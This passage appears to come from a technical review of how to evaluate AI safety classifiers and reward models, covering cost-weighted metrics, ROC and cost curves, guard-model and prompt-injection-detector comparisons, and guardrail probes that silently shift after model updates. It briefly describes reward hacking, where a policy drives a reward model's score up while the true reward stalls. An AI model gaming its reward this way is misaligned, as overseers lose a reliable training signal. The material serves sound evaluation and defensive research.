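where n refuse and n answer are the numbers of prompts that call for a refusal and for an answer. These numbers weight the two error rates as Kramár and colleagues' weights did, so the same conversion gives

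r = (n refuse / n answer) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

Prevalence here refers to the traffic that the finished system will handle, and the formula assumes that both error rates carry over to it.

The original RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has 740 safety prompts. A model should refuse 490 of them and answer 250, so the first factor is 490/250, or 1.96.

| Share of harmful prompts in deployment | Implied r |
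|---|---|
| 66%, as on the benchmark | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 194 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,958 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 196,000 |

If 1 in 1,000 prompts to a service is harmful, choosing its reward model by this score therefore means treating a harmful answer as about 2,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. That weighting may be defensible for some harms, but it results from how many prompts of each kind the developers collected.

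A benchmark's mix of prompts can make pairwise accuracy favor the reward model that costs a team more. Suppose two reward models prefer a refusal exactly when a detector would flag the prompt, one following detector A at 1% FPR and the other detector B at 20% FPR. On 490 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the first has an accuracy of 79.8% and the second 90.6%. But for a team with r = 100 and 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, the second costs 0.204 per prompt, about five times as much as the first. The team could correct this by matching the mix to its r and prevalence, which requires about ten prompts that should be answered for each one that should be refused. The first reward model would then have an accuracy of 96.4% and the second 81.5%.

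Changing the weights has the same effect as changing the mix of prompts, so nobody has to discard any prompts. When a benchmark averages over subsets, each subset's share of the score depends on its weight rather than its number of prompts. RewardBench 2 takes an unweighted average over six domains, so safety makes up a sixth of the final score although it supplies 450 of the 1,865 prompts. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, the one with the highest safety accuracy, 96.9%, ranks fifteenth overall. The model ranked second overall has a safety accuracy of 91.3%, so it makes almost three times as many safety errors.

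The safety domain may be more one-sided than the original's. Malik and colleagues describe each item as one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. If the noncompliant response is always the correct one, a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. False alarms would then have no weight, and no finite r would describe the score.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

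Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. Training uses their sizes too. The developer samples answers from the language model in training, which researchers call the policy, and adjusts it so that answers scoring above its current average become more likely. In the simplest mathematical version of this method, known as policy gradient, the push on an answer is

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

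A scoring error matters more when the policy is likely to produce the answer and when the score is far off, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how likely the answer is or how large the error is.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make training very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. If that variance is low, the likely answers all score close to the average and training barely changes their probabilities. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove that, for a simplified policy, training can be fast with a reward model that gets almost every pair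 wrong, if it scores one very good answer far above the rest.

Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked answers. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on data that differed in one respect, the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy itself. They constructed a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. Four of the six show the pattern:

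| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

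The negative correlation is largely due to the constructed model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can correlate positively in other collections of reward models. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five trained models in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two made some of them better for training the policy. It does show that accuracy on other models' answers is a poor guide, since the reward model with the best accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers had the worst on the policy's own. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

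Accuracy still matters in longer training. In the first couple of passes, training on some imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward, but the advantage did not last. A reward model with high variance and low accuracy moves the policy quickly in a direction that may be wrong.

### Errors that do no damage

Some reversed pairs are harmless in training, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which ones, using a simplified policy with a single prompt. A wrong score usually does no damage if it stays below the policy's average score, because training won't make that answer more likely. A wrong score also has little effect if the policy almost never produces that answer.

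The helpful errors concern mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and that the policy starts out giving the mediocre answer half the time and the best one 5% of the time. Training on the true rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, because that answer is common and its reward is above average. Progress then stalls. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

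For a borderline medical question, for example, a flat refusal could be a mediocre answer and a careful, limited reply the best one. A policy that usually refuses might keep refusing under a reward model that correctly ranks refusals second. Scoring refusals too low would help the policy move away from them, but if it also often gave dangerous replies that scored above the policy's average score, those would become more likely too. The effect of an error therefore depends on what the policy already does, so the same reward model can be right for one policy and wrong for another.

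Shang and colleagues turned the first of these results into a modified metric, harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a reversed pair if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. "Harm" here means harm to training, not to people, so an unpenalized error may involve a dangerous answer. Ignoring such errors is reasonable only if the reward model will be used for training and not to select answers.

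### How well benchmark accuracy predicts results

The strongest evidence in favour of benchmark accuracy comes from best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each test question, then used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tests covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. None of the tests measured safety, so the correlation doesn't show that the benchmark's safety score predicts fewer harmful answers.

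The same benchmark was much less informative about training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

Starting the reward model from a different model than the policy, for example from Llama Instruct when the policy was a Tulu model, had a larger effect. Performance after training dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. A reward model trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

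Shang and colleagues' experiments, published in April 2026, are less favourable still. They trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the true reward. They then compared the gain in true reward with accuracy on two sets of prompts, those used in training and those of RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM deciding which answer was better in both. Their published results give these rank correlations:

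| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.89 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With 13 reward models, a rank correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.56 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the −0.89 meets that threshold. The table is therefore stronger evidence that none of the three metrics reliably predicts training results than it is for any ranking of the metrics. However, accuracy on RewardBench 2 has the lowest correlation in every row, which is some evidence that unfamiliar prompts make the problem worse.

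Regret gives a more practical comparison. Shang and colleagues define it as the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. Averaged over the four policies, the loss is about 21% when the developer picks by accuracy on RewardBench 2, 16% by accuracy on the training prompts and 6% by harm-aware accuracy. The 6% figure depends on one reward model, which had the highest harm-aware accuracy for three of the policies and was the best teacher for two of those.

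An average accuracy that ignores the policy being trained also can't show that a reward model works well for one policy and fails badly for another. One reward model, internlm2-1.8b, ranked sixth of 13 by accuracy on the training prompts, with 82.8%. It gave the best results of the 13 when used to train the OLMo policy. But when used to train Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the true reward by 1.9, while each of the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained Llama to the original in fewer than 1% of cases.

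*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy predicts results when preferences differ between people. Both answers in each of its 2,830 pairs are of good general quality, but only one meets the particular user's wishes. The best reward model was right about 76% of the time in its best domain. In the main tests, the reward models did not receive the user's history, because adding it in raw form made them less accurate.

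Ma and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with PPO, and call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. That claim is too strong, because the correlations rest on six reward models and one policy with half a billion parameters. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance. The paper's confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, not for the correlations. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations in the same comparison, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few to establish that difference either.

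### Where the findings conflict

The correlation of 0.87 is for best-of-N selection and the negative correlations are for training, so they don't contradict each other. In best-of-N selection, the policy stays fixed and only the order of its answers matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use but can make training arbitrarily slow. Their theory would lead one to expect a high correlation for selection and a weak one for training.

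The two results for best-of-16 selection, 0.87 and 0.26, are harder to reconcile. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models of widely varying quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Ma and colleagues compared six, from only two families. The studies also measured different outcomes. Most of Malik and colleagues' tests have answers that a program can check, while Ma and colleagues had another language model judge each answer against a list of personal requirements. Safety judgements are probably closer to the second case, since people disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

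Lineage may explain part of why Malik and colleagues found a plateau in training while Shang and colleagues found negative correlations. The plateau applies to reward models that matched the policy, whereas Shang and colleagues used public reward models from several families, so most of their combinations were mismatched. Their results only partly fit this explanation. A reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B was the best teacher for both Llama policies and came eleventh of 13 for OLMo, as lineage would predict, but it was also the best teacher for Qwen.

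The studies also differ in how much they tuned training for each reward model. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across a variety of training settings, which gives a reward model that improves the policy slowly time to catch up and lets the developer stop before reward hacking begins. Shang and colleagues trained every policy for two passes with the same settings. Accuracy should matter less in a short, fixed run, where how quickly the policy improves matters more.

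Using ArmoRM as the true reward is another possible cause, because a reward model whose rankings differ from ArmoRM's may be closer to human opinion. But this can't explain everything, because RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 on both sets of prompts and was still the second-best teacher for Llama-3.2-3B by ArmoRM's scores and the best by the GPT judge's. No study has yet varied lineage, training length and label source separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

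### What to report for each use

For best-of-N selection, an evaluator should report regret at the same N, and on answers from the same policy, that the system will use. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics, where reward models score recorded attempts at a task. Among models with similar average errors, those whose verdicts changed more often when the instruction was reworded selected worse attempts and had higher regret.

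The main drawback of regret is that it requires a value for each answer, not only a ranking. For safety, a coarse scale may be enough, with a cost of r for a harmful answer, 1 for a needless refusal and 0 for any acceptable answer. If each set of candidates includes both an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, average regret equals the expected cost of a classifier with the same error rates. The same r can therefore be used for a refusal filter and for a reward model that selects answers in the same product. If all N candidates are harmful, regret is zero even though the user receives a harmful answer, so the evaluator should also report the average cost of the selected answers.

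For training, accuracy on the policy's own answers is more relevant than accuracy on a fixed benchmark, because training scores only those answers. Reward variance should be considered too, but measured after all the reward models are put on a common scale, since doubling every score would quadruple the variance without separating the answers any better. Both measurements depend on the current policy, so a developer who switches to another policy has to repeat them, and a long run may require repeating them as the policy changes. Because every metric predicted the outcome only weakly in Shang and colleagues' experiments, short trial runs with a few shortlisted reward models are worthwhile. A trial could have exposed the failure of internlm2-1.8b on Llama-3.2-1B.

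If the reward model will also be used as a filter with one threshold, the evaluator has to pool answers across prompts and report the miss rate and false positive rate at that threshold.

Reports should always give results for harmful and harmless prompts separately. Two reward models that each make 74 errors on the original RewardBench's safety prompts both score 90%. Suppose the first makes all its errors on harmful prompts and the second makes all its errors on harmless ones. The first then has a miss rate of 15.1% and no false alarms, while the second has no misses and an FPR of 29.6%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm (r = 100), the first model costs 0.015 per prompt and the second 0.296, about 20 times as much. At r = 10,000, the first costs 1.51 and the second still costs 0.296, so the order reverses. Readers can make this calculation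 for any r if they have both error rates, but not from the combined score of 90% alone.

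## Checking whether two metrics rank the classifiers differently

Metrics with different cost weights often still agree on which of two classifiers is better. Whether they can disagree depends mostly on the two ROC curves, so an evaluator can check before choosing a metric. The evaluator first draws both curves on one graph. If they cross, the evaluator calculates the cost ratio at which the two classifiers' errors are equally costly, then checks whether the deployment's cost ratio is above or below it.

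### When one curve lies above the other

If the convex hull of one classifier's ROC curve lies above the other's at every FPR between 0 and 1, the higher classifier can catch more harm at the same FPR, whatever threshold a user picks for the lower one. With well-chosen thresholds, its expected cost is never higher, at any cost ratio or prevalence. The best F1 gives the same ranking, because catching more harm at the same FPR raises both precision and recall. If both ROC curves are concave, AUC and average precision also give that ranking, so the choice of metric hardly matters.

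In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model of that name for finance, medicine and law, and tested it against other guards on 2,275 items from those fields. At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), ExpGuard catches 86.2% of harmful prompts, while its closest rival, WildGuard, catches 67.0%. At 5% FPR, they catch 91.3% and 78.2%. At the guards' default thresholds, ExpGuard has both fewer false alarms (2.4% against 3.2%) and fewer misses (10.5% against 24.7%). Because every published comparison favours ExpGuard, someone can choose between the two for such prompts without first settling on a cost ratio. The test set is a bigger concern, because it came from the same pipeline as part of ExpGuard's training data and may inflate its results.

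Dents in a ROC curve can make AUC and misclassification cost rank two classifiers differently. Flach and colleagues draw the curve of a classifier tested on 12 items, with an AUC of 0.75 and an area of 0.84 under its convex hull. A second classifier with a smooth curve just below that hull could have an AUC of 0.80 and still have a higher misclassification cost at every cost ratio. But with only 12 items, most of the dents and much of the hull's advantage are due to chance, so the hull is worth trusting only when the test set is large.

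A badly placed default threshold can also put the classifier with the higher curve second on F1 or accuracy.

### When the curves cross

If the hulls cross, each classifier has the lower expected cost at some cost ratios. The joint hull then has a segment that joins a point of one classifier to a point of the other. The slope of this segment gives the cost ratio at which the preference changes, where both classifiers have the same expected cost. For Detectors A and B, that ratio is about 730 when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, as found earlier, and 0.73 on the balanced benchmark. Curves that cross more than once can have several such segments, each with its own ratio.

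A metric can then mislead a team if its implied ratio is on the opposite side of the changeover from the team's ratio, as happened with F1 for A and B on the balanced benchmark. The two ratios can be compared only if they refer to the same prevalence.

The changeover is an estimate. If the benchmark had 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and the two detectors' sampling errors were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 570 to 940. The ratio below which flagging nothing beats Detector A is much less certain. The estimate of 14 is based on five false alarms among 500 harmless requests, and the true value could be from about 5 to 33. A team with r = 100 falls between the two ranges and can choose A with some confidence. A team with r = 700 can't tell from this benchmark which detector is better for it, but it loses little by choosing wrongly so close to the changeover.

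### Cost curves

The ROC graph shows the trade-off between the two errors, but a reader has to work out from slopes which classifier is cheaper and by how much. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, recommend a different graph for most purposes, with expected cost on the vertical axis. Its horizontal axis combines prevalence and the cost ratio into one number between 0 and 1:

x = prevalence × r / (prevalence × r + 1 − prevalence).

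At x = 0 only false alarms matter, and at x = 1 only misses do. The height of the graph is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every item wrong, which works out as

x × (1 − TPR) + (1 − x) × FPR.

For a fixed threshold, TPR and FPR are constants, so this is a straight line from the FPR on the left to the miss rate on the right. Detector A's line at 1% FPR rises from 0.01 to 0.30, and Detector B's line at 20% FPR falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Flagging nothing gives a line from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives one from 1 to 0. A classifier's cost curve follows whichever of its lines is lowest at each x.

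Flach and colleagues explain that the ROC graph and the cost graph hold the same information in different forms. Each point on the ROC graph becomes a line on the cost graph, and each segment of the ROC hull becomes a corner of the cost curve. Two cost curves cross at the ratio where the preferred classifier changes, and the vertical gap between them at any other ratio is the extra cost of choosing the worse one.

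With 1 harmful request in 1,000, the curves of A and B pass through these points:

| Cost ratio r | x | Lowest cost with A | Lowest cost with B | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Flag nothing |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.064 | A at 1% FPR |
| 730 | 0.422 | 0.132 | 0.132 | A or B |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.155 | 0.120 | B at 20% FPR |
| 5,000 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.067 | B at 20% FPR |
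| 50,000 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.020 | Flag everything |

The lowest-cost choice changes at the ratios already found, about 14, 730 and 20,000. At r = 5,000, a team with only Detector A would do better to flag everything, while Detector B would still cut the cost by more than half. AUC ranks B first but does not show where the lowest-cost choice changes.

A team that knows its costs and prevalence exactly needs to compare the classifiers at only one point on this graph's horizontal axis. In *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, Holte and Drummond call evaluation straightforward in that case and propose using the full curves when the conditions are uncertain or may change. A range for r corresponds to an interval on the horizontal axis, and the evaluator only has to check whether the curves cross within it. The graph can also show confidence intervals and whether the difference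 between two classifiers is statistically significant.

A cost curve assumes the best threshold at every ratio, so Flach and colleagues' objection to Hand's analysis applies here too. Drawing the straight line for the threshold in use avoids this problem. If Detector B had a fixed threshold at 20% FPR, its cost at r = 100 would be 0.185 on this scale instead of 0.064. That is about twice the cost of flagging nothing, which is 0.091. A guard model that returns only a verdict has just one such line, and comparing two such models requires only their error rates.

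### Reversals among guard models

Few publications print enough points to draw these graphs. Choi and colleagues are an exception: besides F1, they report the error rates at default thresholds, recall at two low FPRs and expected calibration error. Four of their guards show how far the measures can diverge on the same prompts (all figures are percentages):

| Guard model | F1 | FPR | Miss rate | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR | Calibration error |
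|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 82.9 | 6.7 | 21.9 | 43.5 | 75.4 | 12.6 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 75.5 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 19.3 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 70.5 | 1.3 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 75.6 | 6.8 |
| LlamaGuard 1 | 59.3 | 1.4 | 58.8 | 37.8 | 71.4 | 23.7 |

LlamaGuard 2 leads LlamaGuard 1 by 16 points on F1, but its recall is 15 points lower at 1% FPR and 36 points lower at 5%. The F1 gap comes from LlamaGuard 1's strict default threshold. If an operator loosened it to allow 5% false alarms, LlamaGuard 1 would catch 71.4% of harmful prompts, almost as many as LlamaGuard 2 catches with five times the false alarms. On a test set that was half harmful, its F1 would then be about 81%. All three published operating points of LlamaGuard 2 lie below LlamaGuard 1's hull, so none of them is the cheapest choice at any cost ratio for someone who can adjust LlamaGuard 1's threshold.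 (The published rates are averages over the three fields, so the result may not hold in each of them.)

An operator who can't adjust thresholds only needs to compare two lines on the cost graph. If the error rates stayed the same on traffic with 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, LlamaGuard 1 would have the lower cost when r is below 745, and LlamaGuard 2 would when r is above 745.

The two Aegis-Guard models separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, as their recall at low FPRs shows. They differ in how they treat borderline content, which the Defensive version labels unsafe and the Permissive version labels safe. The Defensive version's F1 is 12 points higher. With 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, however, it has the lower cost per prompt only if r exceeds about 210. At r = 100 its cost per prompt is 0.089, against 0.061 for the Permissive version. The Permissive version also has about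 half the calibration error, so F1 and calibration error rank the two models in opposite orders.

Choi and colleagues' main claim about answers, as opposed to prompts, is more fragile than the F1 scores suggest. ExpGuard leads WildGuard by 15 points on F1, 92.7% to 77.4%, but both catch 64.2% of harmful answers at 1% FPR, and ExpGuard has only a modest lead at 5% FPR, 86.6% to 82.0%. At the default thresholds, ExpGuard raises more false alarms than WildGuard (6.8% against 1.1%) and misses far fewer harmful answers (10.5% against 37.1%). If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, that trade is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about 215 times as bad as a false alarm (r above about 215).

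On Aegis 2.0, a public test set of 1,964 prompts, WildGuard has a higher F1 than LlamaGuard 3 (80.8% against 76.4%), but it flags 41.2% of safe prompts. The ranking reverses at 1% FPR, where WildGuard catches 4.6% of unsafe prompts and LlamaGuard 3 catches 44.1%. A company that picked WildGuard for its F1 and then raised the threshold that far to spare ordinary users would miss almost all unsafe prompts.

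Only a minority of pairs reverse in this way. Choi and colleagues tested eight guards on prompts from the three fields, which gives 28 pairs. Six of these change order between F1 and recall at 1% FPR, and eight change order between F1 and recall at 5% FPR. The same two guards come first and second on all three measures. But among the 12 guards tested on answers from public benchmarks, LlamaGuard 3 has the best average recall at 1% FPR and only the sixth-best average F1.

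### Detectors of prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model disregard its instructions. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors of several kinds on 694 prompts and tested them on three sets from other sources. They repeated the training three times on different samples. Besides AUC they report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts, and recall at low FPRs. Each test set contains a reversal:

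| Test set and detector | AUC | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts worded like attacks: word frequencies | 0.923 | 0.808 | 0.232 |
| The same: DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.878 | 0.731 | 0.352 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions: word frequencies | 0.673 | 0.496 | 0.111 |
| The same: hybrid that sends unclear cases to another model | 0.784 | 0.716 | 0.000 |
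| Standard injection attacks: meaning-based score with added rules | 0.803 | 0.730 | 0.063 |
| The same: RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.643 | 0.100 |

The first reversal is the most quotable but the least certain. That test set has 339 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows at most three false alarms. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's recall across training runs was also 0.19, larger than its lead of 0.12.

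The second is firmer, because the hybrid had zero recall at 1% FPR in all three runs, even though its AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the word-frequency detector. More than 1% of the harmless prompts must have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring attack. Errors at the top of the ranking barely affect AUC, but here they make the detector useless to anyone who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

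The third comes from the largest test set, which has 1,993 harmless prompts. AUC and recall at 1% FPR both favour RoBERTa there, but macro-F1 does not. Macro-F1 depends on a threshold that Akinrele and Gowda chose on validation data from the training sources, and RoBERTa's threshold probably suited the new prompts less well. An operator with some labelled data from its own traffic could correct that.

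Poor calibration can't cause low recall at a fixed FPR, because recalibrating changes the scores' values but not their order, and recall at 1% FPR depends only on the order. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains why some detectors with reasonable AUCs do badly at low FPRs, though they did not measure it. These detectors do badly because they rank some harmless prompts above most attacks, and only a better ranking would fix that. Poor calibration could explain a low macro-F1, which does depend on where the threshold falls.

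### When one change moves the metrics in opposite directions

An evaluator faces the same question when comparing two versions of one classifier. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that read a written question and return a probability or a choice instead of generated text. They gave each model a post to judge, first alone and then with five similar posts and the past decisions on them. For one of the models, Laya, the examples moved the metrics in different directions (accuracy and F1 are percentages):

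| Test set and input | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts, alone | 0.658 | 62.2 | 46.7 |
| Bluesky posts, with examples | 0.723 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| HateXplain posts, alone | 0.604 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| HateXplain posts, with examples | 0.515 | 43.3 | 59.3 |

On the Bluesky posts, the examples improved AUC and F1 but lowered accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, also worsened, from 0.313 to 0.447. Unsafe posts make up 30% of the set, so the error rates can be calculated from accuracy and F1. With the examples, Laya's recall rose from about 55% to 96%, and its FPR from about 35% to 69%. At that share of unsafe posts, the change is an improvement only if a miss is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy fell because it weights the two errors equally, while F1 rose because, at the higher F1 score, it weights a miss about 2.7 times as heavily as a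 false alarm.

Neither version would be much use at this threshold, since a rule that flagged nothing would be 70% accurate. But the higher AUC suggests that the examples helped Laya rank the posts, so the examples might be worth keeping with a better threshold.

The HateXplain result is more worrying for anyone who relies on F1. With the examples, Laya's ranking of offensive and normal posts fell almost to chance, yet its F1 rose by two points. Mazzoni and Failla attribute the rise to Laya flagging many more posts. For the other model, Jev, the examples raised AUC, accuracy and F1 on both sets, so the choice to use them would be the same under any of the three metrics.

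### When the threshold stays and the scores move

AUC can also stay almost constant while a classifier's behaviour changes substantially. If every score rises by the same constant k, each harmful item still ranks the same against each harmless one, because s₁ + k exceeds s₂ + k exactly when s₁ exceeds s₂. AUC and the ROC curve therefore stay the same. But a filter with a fixed threshold T now flags every item whose old score was at least T − k, as if someone had lowered the threshold by k. Its operating point moves along the curve, towards more harmful items caught and more false alarms.

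Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often something like this happens in practice. They trained probes on language models' activations and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced each language model with a later version, keeping the probe and its threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

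No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate (the share of benign prompts flagged) at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the base version of Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, as expected from a lower effective threshold. In the one case where the false-positive rate fell by more than half, an update from one instruction-tuned Mistral model to the next, false positives nearly disappeared and recall fell from 74% to 37%.

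Whether such a change does harm depends on the cost ratio, r. With 1 harmful prompt in 1,000 and r = 100, the first Mistral update raises the expected cost per prompt from 0.070 to 0.172. Flagging nothing has an expected cost of 0.100, so the update makes a useful probe worse than no probe. For r above about 360, the same update happens to lower the expected cost, because catching more harmful prompts outweighs the extra false alarms.

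A team that monitored AUC would have had no warning. Shire and Kim applied a published rule that counts a probe as stale when its AUC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70, and it flagged none of the 18 cases. To use recall at 1% FPR as a better alarm, the evaluator has to apply the old threshold to the new scores, because finding a new threshold for each set of scores hides the shift the alarm is meant to detect.

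Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine cases, which were mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. The other two came from the remaining nine cases, mostly updates between models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. The number of large rises also depends on how strict the threshold is. With thresholds set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the rate at least doubled in five cases instead of ten.

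The updates did more than shift every score by a constant. Shire and Kim also measured the probes at other layers of the models, and in the first group the false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 combinations of update and layer. The change in the average benign score alone predicted the new rate to within that factor in 32 of them. Adding the change in the spread of the scores raised this to 103. The spread matters because a 1% threshold lies far out in the tail of the benign scores, where a slightly wider distribution puts many more prompts above the threshold.

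The operator can repair the threshold without new labels by running the benign prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model, then moving the threshold to the score that only 1% of them reach. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. After the first Mistral update, recall at the new threshold was 35%, down from the original 40%, so the update had slightly weakened the probe's ranking of the highest-scoring prompts. At r = 100, the repaired probe's cost is 0.075 per prompt, close to the 0.070 before the update.

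Comparing how many of the same stored prompts exceed the old threshold before and after an update can show whether a repair is necessary. This comparison identified 94% of the combinations in which the rate had doubled or halved, while the AUC rule identified 2%. The comparison also correctly cleared 89% of the remaining combinations.

Resetting the threshold this way holds the false-positive rate at 1% only if the stored prompts still resemble ordinary traffic. A 1% rate may also no longer minimize expected loss, because an update can change the slope of the ROC curve near the threshold. To check that, the operator has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model as well.

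## Choosing a scoring rule that matches the harms

When two classifiers' ROC curves cross, the right scoring rule depends on what the evaluator knows about the deployment. The evaluator may know the cost ratio r, a range for r, how many flags reviewers can read, or the share of ordinary users a company is willing to block. A rule that suits one of these situations can rank the wrong classifier first in another.

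### When the cost ratio is known

A team that knows r and the prevalence can calculate each detector's expected cost at its best threshold and choose the lower one. Medical researchers often make the same comparison with net benefit:

net benefit = prevalence × TPR − (1 − prevalence) × FPR / r.

The first term is the share of traffic that is harmful and caught. The second subtracts false alarms, with r of them cancelling one catch. In deployment, Detector A at 1% FPR catches 700 harmful requests per million and raises 9,990 false alarms, which cancel about 100 catches at r = 100. Its net benefit is therefore 0.00060, the same as catching 600 harmful requests per million with no false alarms. Detector B's best net benefit at this ratio is 0.00030.

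Net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost, with the cost of a miss as the unit, so the two always rank classifiers alike. A decision curve, which Vickers and colleagues explain, plots net benefit against the threshold probability c. It also shows the net benefit of flagging nothing, which is zero, and of flagging everything. The line for flagging everything matters at high cost ratios. At r = 2,000, the net benefit is 0.00086 for B and 0.00070 for A, but flagging everything already achieves 0.00050, so most of A's apparent benefit doesn't require a detector. Ferrer prefers the normalised expected cost because it already compares the classifier with the better of flagging nothing and flagging everything.

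Two recent proposals rewrite expected cost in terms that practitioners already use. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, define

Cscore = (1 / precision − 1) × recall + r × (1 − recall),

which is the expected cost per harmful item, in false-alarm units. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose weighted accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy with a weight of r on each harmful item and 1 on each harmless one. It equals 1 minus the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every item wrong. At r = 100 and 1 harmful request in 1,000, all five measures agree:

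| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| Normalised expected cost | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Net benefit | 0.00060 | 0.00030 | 0 |
| Cscore | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.909 |

Weighted accuracy stays between 0 and 1, which is why Lombardo and colleagues prefer it to Cscore, but it makes large differences look small. A reader who sees 0.964 for A and 0.936 for B would be unlikely to guess that B's weighted error is 75% higher.

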